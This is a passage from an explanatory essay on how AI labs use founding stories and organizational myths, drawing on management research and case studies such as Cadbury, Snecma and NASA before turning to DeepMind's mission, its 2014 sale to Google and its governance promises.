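# Founding stories and organizational myths at AI labs

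## What a founding story is and how it can carry a culture

A founding story is an account of why and how an organization began, which its members retell to explain what it is now. AI companies often tell such stories, sometimes when defending a contested decision. In May 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a new plan for its legal structure after months of criticism that it was abandoning its charitable origins. Investors by then valued the company at about $300 billion, but its board chair, Bret Taylor, began the case for the plan with its founding in 2015. Near the top of the announcement, he recalled that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, said that the nonprofit still controlled it, and promised that this would continue.

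The management scholar David Boje counts any account of where "we" came from, even a single sentence, as a founding narrative, according to *Organizational memory*, a review of his book *Storytelling Organizations* (2008). Taylor's remark qualifies. It is also an organizational myth, a story, true or false, that a group uses to explain and justify itself. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, traces this sense of "myth" to the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who did fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea during the First World War. The islanders supported their claims to land with stories of ancestors who had come out of the ground at particular spots. Malinowski called such a story a social charter. Schmer-Galunder argues that technology founders do something similar when they present themselves as visionary disruptors, because they are claiming authority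 as well as advertising.

The histories of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic overlap. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 because they wanted a counterweight to Google. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests) controlled by the nonprofit. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, in 2021. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and the safety researcher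 Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic. Many people in one lab's story now work for another lab, and some of them tell counter-stories, or rival accounts of the same episodes, as do competitors, journalists and courts.

### Culture and its three levels

Whether a founding story affects a company depends on what a culture is. Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also advised companies for decades, gave an influential definition in *The Concept of Organizational Culture*, the opening chapter of a 2010 book. He defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group came to share as it solved the problems of surviving in its environment and holding itself together. Because these assumptions worked well enough for members to consider them valid, members teach them to newcomers as the right way to perceive,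 think and feel.

Schein describes how one person's opinion becomes a group's assumption. Sales fall at a young firm, and a manager says that it must advertise more. If the group tries this and sales recover, the opinion becomes a shared value, and after enough successes it becomes an assumption that nobody debates. Members tend to forget that it was ever a proposal. Some beliefs can't be tested this way. Schein includes moral convictions among them, and often strategy, since the link between a strategy and a firm's performance is hard to prove. Members confirm these beliefs by reassuring one another. Much of what AI labs believe about their own purpose is of this kind. For example, quarterly results can't show that the world is safer because a particular company builds powerful AI before its rivals do.

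Schein separates three levels of culture by how easily an observer can see them. Artifacts are whatever a visitor sees and hears, including buildings, manners, rituals, published lists of values and the stories people tell. Espoused values are the ideals and reasons members give when asked. Basic assumptions, which members take for granted, lie underneath and do most to determine behavior. In an earlier article, *Organizational Culture* (1990), Schein applies these levels to a high-technology manufacturer he calls the Action Company. A visitor would notice open offices, frantic activity and fights in meetings. Employees would explain that a fast-growing field demands hard work and quick solutions. Longer inquiry brought out the assumptions that people can find the truth only by arguing until one idea survives, and that the company is a family which protects members whose ideas turn out badly.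 An observer unaware of the second assumption would mistake the fights for signs that the company was breaking up.

The levels can conflict. Hewlett-Packard promised consensus and teamwork in its "HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. Schein therefore warns that an espoused value may guide conduct, but may also be an aspiration or a rationalization.

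### Why Schein ranks stories second

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), the book that opening chapter comes from, Schein lists twelve "embedding mechanisms", or ways leaders pass on a culture. The six primary ones are actions that show what leaders assume: what they regularly notice and measure, how they react to crises, where they put resources, what they model and coach, whom they reward, and whom they hire, promote or push out. The six secondary ones are organizational structure, procedures, rituals, the design of buildings, stories, and formal statements such as charters.

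Schein argues for this ranking on the grounds that, in a growing organization, the secondary mechanisms work only if they agree with the primary ones. Otherwise, staff ignore them or come into conflict over them. His examples from industrial safety apply easily to AI. A former chief executive of the aluminum company Alcoa made safety the first item on every meeting's agenda, and workers understood that he meant it. Schein also describes supervisors whose bosses talk about safety but reward reliability and productivity. A moving story about the firm's devotion to safety would not help those supervisors much, because they already know that promotions depend on reliability and productivity.

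Once an organization has matured, its stories, procedures and creeds can become the main things that keep the culture in place. They constrain leaders who want to change it and help determine who becomes a leader. The labs are hard to classify as young or mature. DeepMind is sixteen years old and Anthropic is five, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired most of their staff since 2023. Schein's 1990 article allows that a group with little common history may have no overarching culture. In that case, a founding story might be one of the few things all employees share, or it might matter only to early employees.

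Boje doubts that leaders create cultures, because anthropologists find cultures highly resistant to change. Schein himself thinks it dangerous to work out a culture from its stories alone, because a story compresses its message and a listener who lacks the background can easily get it wrong. He gives two stories about Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). In one, Olsen said of the first IBM personal computer that he would fire the engineer who designed it. That story is a fair guide to his views, since he did find the machine inelegant. In the other, he asked who would ever want a computer in their home, and people have retold this for years to show that he failed to see home computing coming. Olsen did say this, but he was talking about computers that would control everything in a house, and he welcomed computers at home for work and play.

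### From an episode to a lesson

Another incident at DEC helps show how a story could carry a culture. When the company was very young, a new finance chief told the executive committee that one product line was in trouble. The vice president who ran it had not seen the figures and had no answers. To general surprise, Olsen blew up at the vice president for not knowing his own business, rather than at the finance chief who had ambushed him.

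Suppose a colleague describes this meeting to a manager who joins ten years later. The colleague has selected one episode from hundreds of meetings at which nobody shouted. The colleague casts Olsen as the one who sees what matters and the vice president as the one who fails, and reduces the finance chief's grandstanding to a detail. The colleague then draws the lesson that the company forgives bad results but not a manager who is unaware of them. Some weeks later, the new manager has a poor quarter to report, remembers the story, goes through the figures the night before and arrives with a plan. The story has now guided someone in a situation that the original meeting did not cover. But the lesson will not last long if Olsen doesn't object when the next vice president arrives unprepared.

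The teller has choices at each step. A cynical colleague could use the same meeting to teach that finance chiefs are dangerous. *Rhetorical History as Institutional Work* (Suddaby, Israelsen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on how organizations use history, identifies three relevant techniques. Narrators choose which events to include, and listeners who hear two events in order tend to assume that the first caused the second. Narrators also divide time into periods, which can make a change look sharper than it was, and draw analogies between past and present. Analogy matters most when a lab applies its founding story to a new decision, because someone has to judge whether the two situations are alike, and that person is usually the one who wants the decision.

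### The past as a resource

Rhetorical history is the strategic use of the past to persuade the people a firm depends on. In *Rhetorical history as a source of competitive advantage*, Suddaby, Foster and Quinn Trank (2010) argued that the ability to manage history can be a rare asset that competitors struggle to copy. According to *The strategic use of historical narratives*, managers also fit the account to a particular concern and audience. Recruits and regulators may therefore hear different versions of the same event.

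People often use rhetorical history to legitimate a choice, which means making it appear proper or necessary. One way is to present the choice as continuous with the past. When Procter & Gamble adopted three-year financial targets, a practice it had long disavowed, its executives presented them as faithful to the company's old commitment to growth. A teller can also legitimate a break with the past by describing the earlier period as untenable.

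Such stories often persuade through dull repetition, and observers tend to infer the intent behind them afterwards, from the results, according to the 2023 review by Suddaby and colleagues. A chief executive who tells a convenient story may simply believe it. Tellers also can't say anything they like, because an account has to be plausible to people who know something of the past, and others can hold the company to it once it is in circulation. Boje found people at Wal-Mart asking what Sam Walton, the founder, would do. Management told his story during scandals to show that its conduct fitted his vision, but a critic can ask the same question and conclude that it did not.

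The counterpart to selection is organizational forgetting, in which an organization's later accounts repeatedly leave out a documented and relevant episode. Researchers have studied, for example, a French aeronautics firm whose internal communications left out American and German contributions to its success. The term describes what an organization publishes, so the people involved may still remember the episode.

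The last term, decoupling, comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) used "myth" to mean a society's settled ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a research unit, which is broader than a company's own story. Organizations adopt these structures because they bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. When the structures conflict with the work, the organization decouples the two. Its goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and data on results are no longer visible. Hospitals, in their phrase, "treat, not cure" patients. Meyer and Rowan thought a display of confidence might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts in a difficult situation, and they did not regard decoupling as fraud.

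Decoupling at an AI lab means a gap between what the lab says it does and what it does. Meyer and Rowan expected such gaps where outsiders have trouble judging the output, and gave research and development units as one example. This describes AI labs only partly, because customers can find out within days whether a model writes good software. But they have no comparable way to find out whether the lab took enough care before releasing it. If Meyer and Rowan are right, decoupling is more likely in how much care a lab takes, which is the subject of many of the labs' founding stories, than in how well its models perform.

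### Three questions and their tests

Anyone who compares a lab's founding story with the record can ask what the story justifies, what it leaves out, and whether the lab still follows the practice it describes. Each question needs a test, because readers can find hypocrisy or continuity in any company's history, depending on whether they are hostile or loyal to it.

A lab uses a founding story to justify a decision only when someone speaking for the lab offers the past as a reason for the present choice. Taylor's announcement does this, but a timeline on a company website does not. The choice also has to be a particular one, such as a product release or a change of legal form, since a general claim to have always cared about safety fits every decision equally well. It also helps to check which choices the lab defended with the same episode in earlier years, because an episode used to support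 opposite policies cannot have required either of them.

An episode counts as left out of a lab's founding story only if it is documented, relevant and missing from the lab's own later accounts. Documents from the time, sworn testimony or reporting with identifiable sources can count as documentation, but rumor cannot. An episode is relevant if a listener who knew about it would draw a different lesson from the story. Showing that it is missing requires checking a range of the lab's later accounts, because a single short biography that skips it proves little. If the lab's leaders have discussed the episode openly and repeatedly, it has not been left out. Litigation has made public far more of OpenAI's early correspondence than of DeepMind's or Anthropic's, so a longer list of omissions for OpenAI may partly reflect better documentation.

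To find out whether a practice survives, a researcher can describe it as something an observer could have watched, including who did what and under which conditions, and then check what the lab did the last time similar conditions arose. A new statement of commitment is not enough, because it is another artifact. Schein's primary mechanisms suggest better places to look, including budgets, promotions and conduct in a crisis. The lab may have kept the practice, dropped it, or kept the name while changing what people do. If no similar occasion has come up, the question stays open.

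All three tests are limited because outsiders mostly see the public versions of these stories, in blog posts, interviews, charters and testimony. What a manager tells a new hire over lunch gets out only through leaks, lawsuits and former employees, who have interests of their own. Public versions are good evidence of what a lab wants to justify but much weaker evidence of what its staff believe. Even someone who joined the lab might not learn quickly what its staff believe. Schein thought that the rules a group teaches newcomers reveal only the surface of its culture, and that members learn the rest once they have permanent status and the inner circle lets them in.

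## What studies of older organizations show

Researchers have had better access to some older organizations than outsiders have to AI labs. They have read decades of company bulletins, checked managers' memories against board minutes, and arranged for new employees to hear different stories. This work helps with questions that a lab's public accounts can't settle, such as whether its story describes anything unusual and whether hearing it makes staff act differently.

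### Seven stories that many companies tell

In 1983 Joanne Martin, Martha Feldman, Mary Jo Hatch and Sim Sitkin compared stories from a wide variety of organizations. Such stories often carry a uniqueness claim, a suggestion that this organization is unlike any other. But the researchers found seven stories that recurred in virtually identical form from one organization to the next, and they called this the uniqueness paradox. Each of the seven deals with a question that employees have about their employer:

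- What happens when a senior person breaks a rule?
- Is the big boss human?
- Can the little person rise to the top?
- Will I get fired?
- Will the organization help me if I have to move?
- How will the boss react to mistakes?
- How will the organization deal with obstacles?

Two versions of the rule-breaking story match closely. At IBM, a young woman who checked badges stopped the chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., because he was wearing the wrong one for the area. His companions were indignant, but Watson waited while one of them fetched the right badge. At Revlon, a new receptionist told the founder, Charles Revson, that he couldn't take away the sign-in sheet. Revson asked whether she knew who he was. When she said no, he told her to find out when she picked up her final paycheck. In both stories, a powerful person breaks a rule and a junior employee whose job is to enforce it objects. Only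 the ending differs. The other six stories also have flattering and unflattering versions.

The researchers thought these seven stories had spread because each touches a conflict between what organizations need and what employees value. They traced the stories about rules, human bosses and rising to the top to the conflict between organizational hierarchy and many employees' belief in equality. Employees also want security, but their employers may need to dismiss them, relocate them or punish their mistakes. The story about obstacles concerns how much control anyone has over events. The researchers also suggested why tellers believe their own version is special. Telling a flattering story lets people take some credit for belonging to an exceptional institution, while an unflattering one lets them distance themselves from an exceptionally bad one.

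Later studies have found similar patterns elsewhere. *What is the story?* found the uniqueness paradox in patients' stories that a Welsh health-care campaign brought to board meetings for board members to learn from. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* examined official culture statements. Companies wrote that living up to an official culture helps set a company apart from competitors, but they defined culture in strikingly similar ways, and nearly all relied on a set of core values.

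A company may still be unusual, and the common story its employees tell may describe something that rarely happens elsewhere. To know this, a listener would need evidence from outside the story, such as how often junior employees at IBM stopped senior ones and whether this happened more than at other companies.

### How Cadbury acquired a Quaker explanation

A founding story can also be much younger than the events it describes. The British chocolate maker Cadbury was known for treating its workers well, and people commonly credited the owning family's Quaker faith. In a 1993 study based on extensive research in the company's historical collection, Michael Rowlinson and John Hassard traced how the firm's own histories, especially those from around its 1931 centenary, came to attribute its labor institutions to Quaker belief. In their view, the firm had set up many of these institutions for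 reasons it shared with other employers, including the growth of the labor movement and the management ideas of the time, and largely gave them a religious meaning afterwards.

Rowlinson and Hassard called this the invention of a corporate culture. They meant that the histories had added a causal link between the Cadburys' Quakerism and the institutions, both of which were real. They also criticized writers on corporate culture who, without doing much historical research, assume that a founder created the culture and arrange a company's past to fit.

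One way to test such a link is to look at other employers with the same beliefs. In *Source criticism corporate history and corporate social responsibility*, Rowlinson, Hassard and Smith (2015) fault a later writer on Cadbury for overlooking unflattering evidence about Quaker industrialists. They cite Karl Marx's account of employers who resisted the Ten Hours Act of 1847, a British law that limited the working hours of women and young people. Some told the factory inspectors that they would disregard it, and Marx singled out a letter from a philanthropist named Ashworth as "repulsive in its Quaker manner". Marx was not a neutral witness, and one harsh employer doesn't show that faith made no difference at Cadbury. But the example does show that Quaker belief was not enough to produce good treatment of workers, so anyone who offers it as the explanation has to say what else contributed.

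Managers' memories of more recent events can have the same weakness. In the 1960s, Cadbury diversified, reorganized itself into divisions and merged with another company, and its culture changed. The prevalent view, based mostly on interviews with managers years later, was that management had intended this cultural change. *Strategy, structure and culture* questions this view using documents from the time, particularly the board's minutes. Minutes record decisions better than motives, but the people writing them didn't know how the decade would turn out. Managers interviewed years later did know, and could easily have come to remember separate decisions as a plan.

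### What a French engine maker left out

Anteby and Molnár (2012), in *Collective Memory Meets Organizational Identity*, studied how a company can remove a meaning from its past, rather than add one as Cadbury's histories did. They analyzed 309 internal bulletins that the French aircraft-engine maker Snecma produced over almost fifty years. The French state had created Snecma in 1945 by nationalizing older engine firms, and the company's self-image was thoroughly French. Two parts of its history fit this image poorly. German engineers designed its early jet engines after the Second World War, and it later built its best-selling airliner engine with General Electric, an American company.

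Anteby and Molnár found that the bulletins dealt with such awkward facts in two ways. In what they call "structural omission", the writers repeatedly leave out the contradictory fact. In "preemptive neutralization", the writers mention it but surround it with things that readers value about the company, so that it no longer seems contradictory. For example, an article about a foreign partnership might dwell on the French engineering that made it possible. A researcher who searches a company's publications only for missing episodes would therefore overlook the second method.

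The study's main strength is its long run of bulletins, because decades of omissions are unlikely to be oversights. Anteby and Molnár argue that this repeated forgetting helped the company's identity to last. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because they studied a single firm and had no similar company that discussed its foreign engineers freely and then lost its identity. Government ownership and military customers could also have preserved Snecma's French identity.

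A pattern of omission does not prove that someone planned it. People can stop sharing memories because of an unrelated change, such as a reorganization that breaks up their group. In other cases managers deliberately suppress memories, by influencing the press after a serious incident and later by silencing people who want others to remember it. Telling accidental from deliberate omission requires evidence about how people wrote the accounts, as well as the accounts themselves.

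### NASA's image of itself after Apollo

The best-known case of an organization keeping its self-image after its practices changed comes from the inquiry into a NASA accident. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

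The Board traced part of that culture to the Apollo program, which left NASA with a "can-do" attitude and a belief, shared by many outsiders, that it was close to an ideal organization. The Board used the policy scholar Garry Brewer's term for this self-image, the "perfect place". It said NASA staff held on to this image while the agency changed from designing new spacecraft at almost any cost to flying the same vehicles repeatedly on a tight budget.

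The Board showed this by comparing the image with facts it could check. The shuttle program's workforce, including contractors, had fallen from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 after only four test flights, although the Board still considered it experimental in 2003. The design requirements did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which the Board had usable images, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem.

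The most telling evidence came from Columbia's last flight, when engineers who were worried about the wing tried to get pictures of it in orbit and managers ended the effort. The engineers found that they had to show the shuttle was unsafe to bring home, which they couldn't do without the pictures. An organization with the rigor that NASA associated with Apollo would have asked them to show that it was safe. The Board also saw strong similarities to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers who warned against launching in cold weather had likewise been expected to prove that it was unsafe. These similarities made it harder to blame the loss of Columbia on a few managers on one mission.

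Accident inquiries have a built-in bias, though. The Board knew how the flight had ended and looked for faults in an organization that had just failed. Other agencies may have equally outdated pictures of themselves but no accident to prompt an investigation. The Board also named budget cuts, schedule pressure and compromises in the shuttle's original design among the causes. It made a strong case that NASA's image no longer matched its practice, but it could not measure how much the image contributed to the deaths. The image also overstated Apollo's own record, since a launch-pad fire killed three of that program's astronauts in 1967.

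### How a success story can drown out criticism

People in a company can keep believing an outdated story even when the chief executive doubts it. In *Narratives and Organizational Dynamics*, Geiger and Antonacopoulou (2009) studied a British company of about 400 people they call Bio-Mule. It began as a respected research unit inside a chemical conglomerate. After becoming independent in 1999, it moved into manufacturing drugs for small biotechnology firms. In 2004 its owners invested heavily in large new production facilities. The company struggled to get them running properly, lost a key customer, and was in a severe financial crisis when the researchers arrived in 2006.

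They interviewed 38 employees, four representatives of client firms and an outside consultant. When asked what made the company successful, 91% of senior managers, 86% of middle managers and 87% of operational staff credited "customer intimacy", which meant working closely with each client and doing whatever that client wanted. Some had joined after the company left the conglomerate, so they were repeating an account of events they had not seen. One junior employee said that staff were "getting brainwashed with it" and that senior managers told the story all the time.

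The critics thought customer intimacy was now part of the problem, because a drug manufacturer needs stable processes that regulators can approve, and Bio-Mule kept changing its processes to please clients. The chief executive said this, as did a few people in quality assurance and manufacturing, but the researchers estimated that only 7% of middle managers agreed. That would be about one person in their sample of thirteen, yet they quote two team leaders who held the view, so the percentages are best read as rough.

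Geiger and Antonacopoulou attribute the story's survival to a feedback loop. Because staff let clients change the processes, the processes never became reliable, and the company lacked approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. Clients then lost confidence and insisted on supervising the work closely. One client said they had to control what Bio-Mule did because it lacked experience. Staff, however, saw the constant contact as proof that clients valued intimacy, when it was a symptom of the company's failure. The more trouble the company had, the more of this apparent confirmation they received.

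The researchers don't think anyone set out to silence the critics. People heard the objections and even repeated them to interviewers, but the company still did not question its basic assumption. This danger differs from managers punishing dissent, so a policy that protects people who speak up would do little about it. Self-censorship can add to the problem. *Narratives as Sources of Stability and Change in Organizations*, a review of research on such stories by Vaara, Sonenshein and Boje, describes a study in which working professionals wrote about an issue privately and then in a memo to a boss, subordinate or colleague. The memos contained more economic and less moral language than the private versions.

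Bio-Mule may be an extreme case, as Geiger and Antonacopoulou acknowledge. They also relied on people's recollections, gathered over eleven days during a crisis, so they could not watch the story take hold. Part of what they saw has a simpler explanation, which is that a company that is short of money and has just lost a major client has good reason to do what its remaining clients ask, whatever stories its staff tell.

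Some scholars expect stories to make organizations more flexible. Bartel and Garud (2009), in *The Role of Narratives in Sustaining Organizational Innovation*, argue that a collection of stories about past projects can help people with different expertise understand one another and find new uses for old ideas. A database of solutions, they argue, is little help to people who have never faced the problems it covers. Their paper is theoretical, and they limit the argument to large organizations that exist to innovate and already support collaboration. Their argument is compatible with the Bio-Mule paper if the number of stories matters. Bartel and Garud have in mind an organization with many accounts of different projects, some of them unfinished, while almost everyone at Bio-Mule gave the same explanation for its success.

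### Whether hearing a story changes behavior

None of these cases can isolate the effect of a story, because employees who hear it also respond to pay, promotion and the people around them. Suppose a company tells a story about an engineer who stayed late to help a colleague, and its staff are unusually helpful. The story may have made them so, but the company may also pay bonuses for teamwork, promote helpful people, or attract applicants who were already helpful. Edgar Schein ranks what leaders reward above what they recount, which would suggest that the bonuses and promotions matter more than the story. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to vary the story while keeping everything else the same.

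Joanne Martin and Melanie Powers tested how stories and statistics affect belief. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Stories Persuade* (2003), they tried to convince business students that a company had a policy of avoiding layoffs. One group heard only a story, a second saw statistics showing that the company had much lower turnover than its competitors, a third got both, and a fourth read a policy statement by an executive. The students who heard only the story were the most likely to believe in the policy, even though the third group had the same story plus the statistics. One possible reason is that the figures prompted students to start evaluating the claim. Turnover is also an indirect measure of layoffs, because it normally includes people who resign.

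People may also remember stories better than statistics. When economists tested people again after a day, the effect of statistics on their beliefs had faded by more than twice as much as the effect of stories. But students judging an unfamiliar company have little other evidence. *Stories vs Statistics* (2018) points out that most earlier research of this kind used people without professional experience doing unfamiliar tasks, so it is unclear whether trained managers are as easily swayed. Employees can also see whether their colleagues lose their jobs, which is evidence the students lacked.

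The best evidence on conduct comes from Sean Martin's *Stories About Values and Valuable Stories* (2016), a field experiment with 632 new hires at a large information technology company. The company emphasized "self-transcendent" values, meaning concern for others over oneself. According to Beasley's *Stories Make Your Values Stick*, members of the company told the new hires stories in which the main character was either a leader or a low-level employee, and either upheld or violated the company's values. Martin then tracked how much the new hires helped others and how often they behaved unethically.

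New hires who heard stories about low-level employees upholding the values did more to help others and engaged in less deviant behavior than those who heard similar stories about leaders. Beasley reports that stories about admirable leaders taught new hires which values the company professed but influenced their behavior less, largely because new hires identified with people more like themselves. Waikar (2021), in *Want to Learn How Things Really Work at Your New Job?*, describes other studies that fit this explanation, in which people of all ranks looked to low-level colleagues to learn an organization's social norms.

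After hearing stories about a leader's misconduct, new hires helped others less but also misbehaved less. Both effects were stronger than when the wrongdoer was a junior employee. One reading is that the new hires became cautious and avoided anything that was not clearly part of their job. If they had simply copied the leader, they would have misbehaved more.

This experiment is relevant to founding stories because their main characters are nearly always leaders. Martin's results suggest that such a story is a good way to tell recruits what a company claims to value and a weaker way to change what they do. But Martin's stories were about following or breaking values at work, and a story about why a company exists might affect people differently, for instance by making a routine task seem important. His main comparisons are also between kinds of stories, so they do not measure the effect of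 storytelling itself. And he studied newcomers, who have seen little of the company. An employee of five years, who knows which colleagues got promoted, may take much less notice of a story.

Founding stories may have larger effects on people outside the company. Vaara and colleagues describe a statistical study which found that entrepreneurs' storytelling helped them raise capital by making the firm's identity and plans easier to understand. Investors won over by a story can change a company a great deal, even if its staff never think about the story again. Job applicants drawn in by a story could do the same. Martin's experiment could not show whether a story had attracted people or put them off, because everyone in it had already joined the company. If a founding story works mainly by drawing in people who already agree with it, an experiment on new hires will miss most of its effect.

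## DeepMind's mission to solve intelligence

For much of its history, DeepMind has summed up its mission as "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". The plan is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then apply it to science, medicine and other problems. The founders also wanted a say in who could use such a powerful technology, and they reportedly attached conditions when they sold the company to Google in 2014, though what happened to those conditions is much less well known than the mission.

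### How the wording changed

DeepMind has aimed to solve intelligence from the start. In August 2010, shortly before the company was founded, Demis Hassabis gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay about ways to build AGI. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him stalling before he said the term.

The famous sentence is harder to date. Hassabis has told Fortune that it was the explicit mission in 2010, according to Business Chief's *Inside Google Deepmind's CEO's Plans For The Future of AI*. But the easily traced published examples date from after the sale. IBTimes UK quoted him using a version of it at a Google event, and the EA Forum page *DeepMind* cites a February 2016 profile in the Observer as its source. The exact wording may therefore date from a few years after the company was founded.

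Other versions soon appeared. DeepMind's employer profile on the careers site Escape the City, undated but from after the sale, has "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." This drops the claim that AI can solve everything and adds a promise that the results will be good. In December 2019, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019) gave the mission as "to unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". This version puts the questions before intelligence and narrows "everything else" to questions a scientist might ask.

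A third-party company profile on RocketList gives DeepMind's mission as "to solve intelligence, to advance science, and ultimately benefit humanity", which is close to wording DeepMind used in the early 2020s and names science as a separate goal. After DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, the new unit shortened the mission on its website to "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The new version adds responsibility but drops science and solving intelligence, and it would suit almost any AI company.

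Hassabis himself has kept closer to the original version of the mission. When he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, Hassabis (2026) wrote that he had been working towards AGI his whole life and would now focus on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs. None of these versions names a use of AI that the lab would refuse, or anyone with the power to refuse it.

### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

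People who tell DeepMind's story as a success usually cite AlphaGo as evidence that the company was learning to solve intelligence, and AlphaFold as evidence that intelligence could then solve other problems. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold's predictions rivaled experimental results for many proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

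The order of events doesn't quite fit the formula, though, because AlphaFold solved a major scientific problem before anyone had built AGI. It is a specialized system that DeepMind trained on known protein structures, and it can't play Go or hold a conversation. A skeptic could take its success as evidence that a lab interested in science should build specialized tools. David Baker, who won the other half of the prize for designing new proteins, had worked on proteins for decades without any mission to solve intelligence.

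A defender of the formula could answer that the people, methods and computing power DeepMind gathered for general AI made AlphaFold possible. This is plausible, but it supports a more modest claim, that pursuing general AI has produced useful science along the way. Nobody can test whether an equally well-funded lab working only on biology would have achieved the same in that decade.

The Nobel Prize is still good evidence that Hassabis meant what he said about science. According to people familiar with the effort, he methodically pursued a Nobel as one of DeepMind's business objectives. Others recalled being surprised that he did not prioritize a financial trading project, which had reached exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock before it disbanded. Edgar Schein would consider such choices about resources better evidence of a culture than any mission statement.

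### What the formula justifies

The formula gives DeepMind a reason to work on general AI before more urgent problems. Hassabis once called the lab's work "potentially a meta-solution to any problem", according to Techadvisorom's *Google DeepMind the story behind the world's leading AI startup*. If a single technology could cure diseases and fix the climate, building it first might help more people than working on either problem directly. This argument depends on AGI arriving soon enough and remaining under control, and AlphaFold's success doesn't prove that either will happen.

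At the Google event, Hassabis also compared DeepMind to NASA's Apollo program. The comparison helps justify spending a great deal on one distant goal. But a Moon landing was easy to verify, while researchers still disagree about what would count as solving intelligence, so a lab can keep citing that mission indefinitely.

The formula also helps explain the sale to Google, which paid a reported £400 million. DeepMind's profile on Escape the City presented the acquisition as a way to expand the scale of the lab's work. The video journalist Cleo Abram, introducing Hassabis in a 2026 interview, said he sold the company specifically because Google promised to let it focus on research, according to Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. Sebastian Mallaby, author of the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, puts more weight on money. In his account,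 summarized in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis understood when he sold that the race would be won by whoever could afford to stay in it.

Hassabis has also presented commercial work as a means to the mission. His 2019 post listed collaborations with other Alphabet companies among the things DeepMind had built to achieve its long-term goal. More recently, he has drawn on the company's early years to explain its pace. CCStartup's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) describes him talking to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, every day, in a competitive environment he called "ferocious". By 2026, being a startup meant shipping products quickly at the center of one of the world's largest companies, rather than working on AGI when few others would, as it had in 2010.

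### What is known about the 2014 sale

When Google bought DeepMind, the press reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Later accounts add a ban on military use. Hassabis has said that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left the lab in June 2026, quotes this remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He calls the ban DeepMind's founding promise, although the founders obtained it about four years after they started the company.

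In 2019, Hodson, citing an unnamed source, reported a further contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. Suleyman pressed Google harder for such a board than the other founders did, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography.

Neither company has published these agreements, so outsiders depend on what the people involved remember or choose to disclose. Mallaby's book is the fullest account. He spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also with other people who knew him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book is strong evidence of how Hassabis now understands the sale, but it can't fully replace the contract, because a seller has reason to remember the protections he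 won as firmer than they were.

An outsider can't tell whether the military ban had exceptions or an end date, or whether it would cover Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, which DeepMind's staff built with people from the rest of Google. The evidence supports saying that Google now does something Hassabis says it promised not to do, but without these details it doesn't show that Google has breached a contract.

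In 2018, DeepMind and its founders signed a pledge, organized by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. That year Google also published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google did so after about 4,000 employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

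### From an ethics board to a seat at the table

The New York Times reported in 2023 that the ethics board met only once, in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months after that meeting, partly because he feared what DeepMind might build under Google.

DeepMind's founders then tried to win more independence. According to a 2021 report in The Wall Street Journal, they spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing in part that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in spring 2021. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the plan as a spin-out under a semi-independent board and says Pichai refused it.

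Hassabis told Mallaby that he had initially wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to focus on building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. He thought a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ...".

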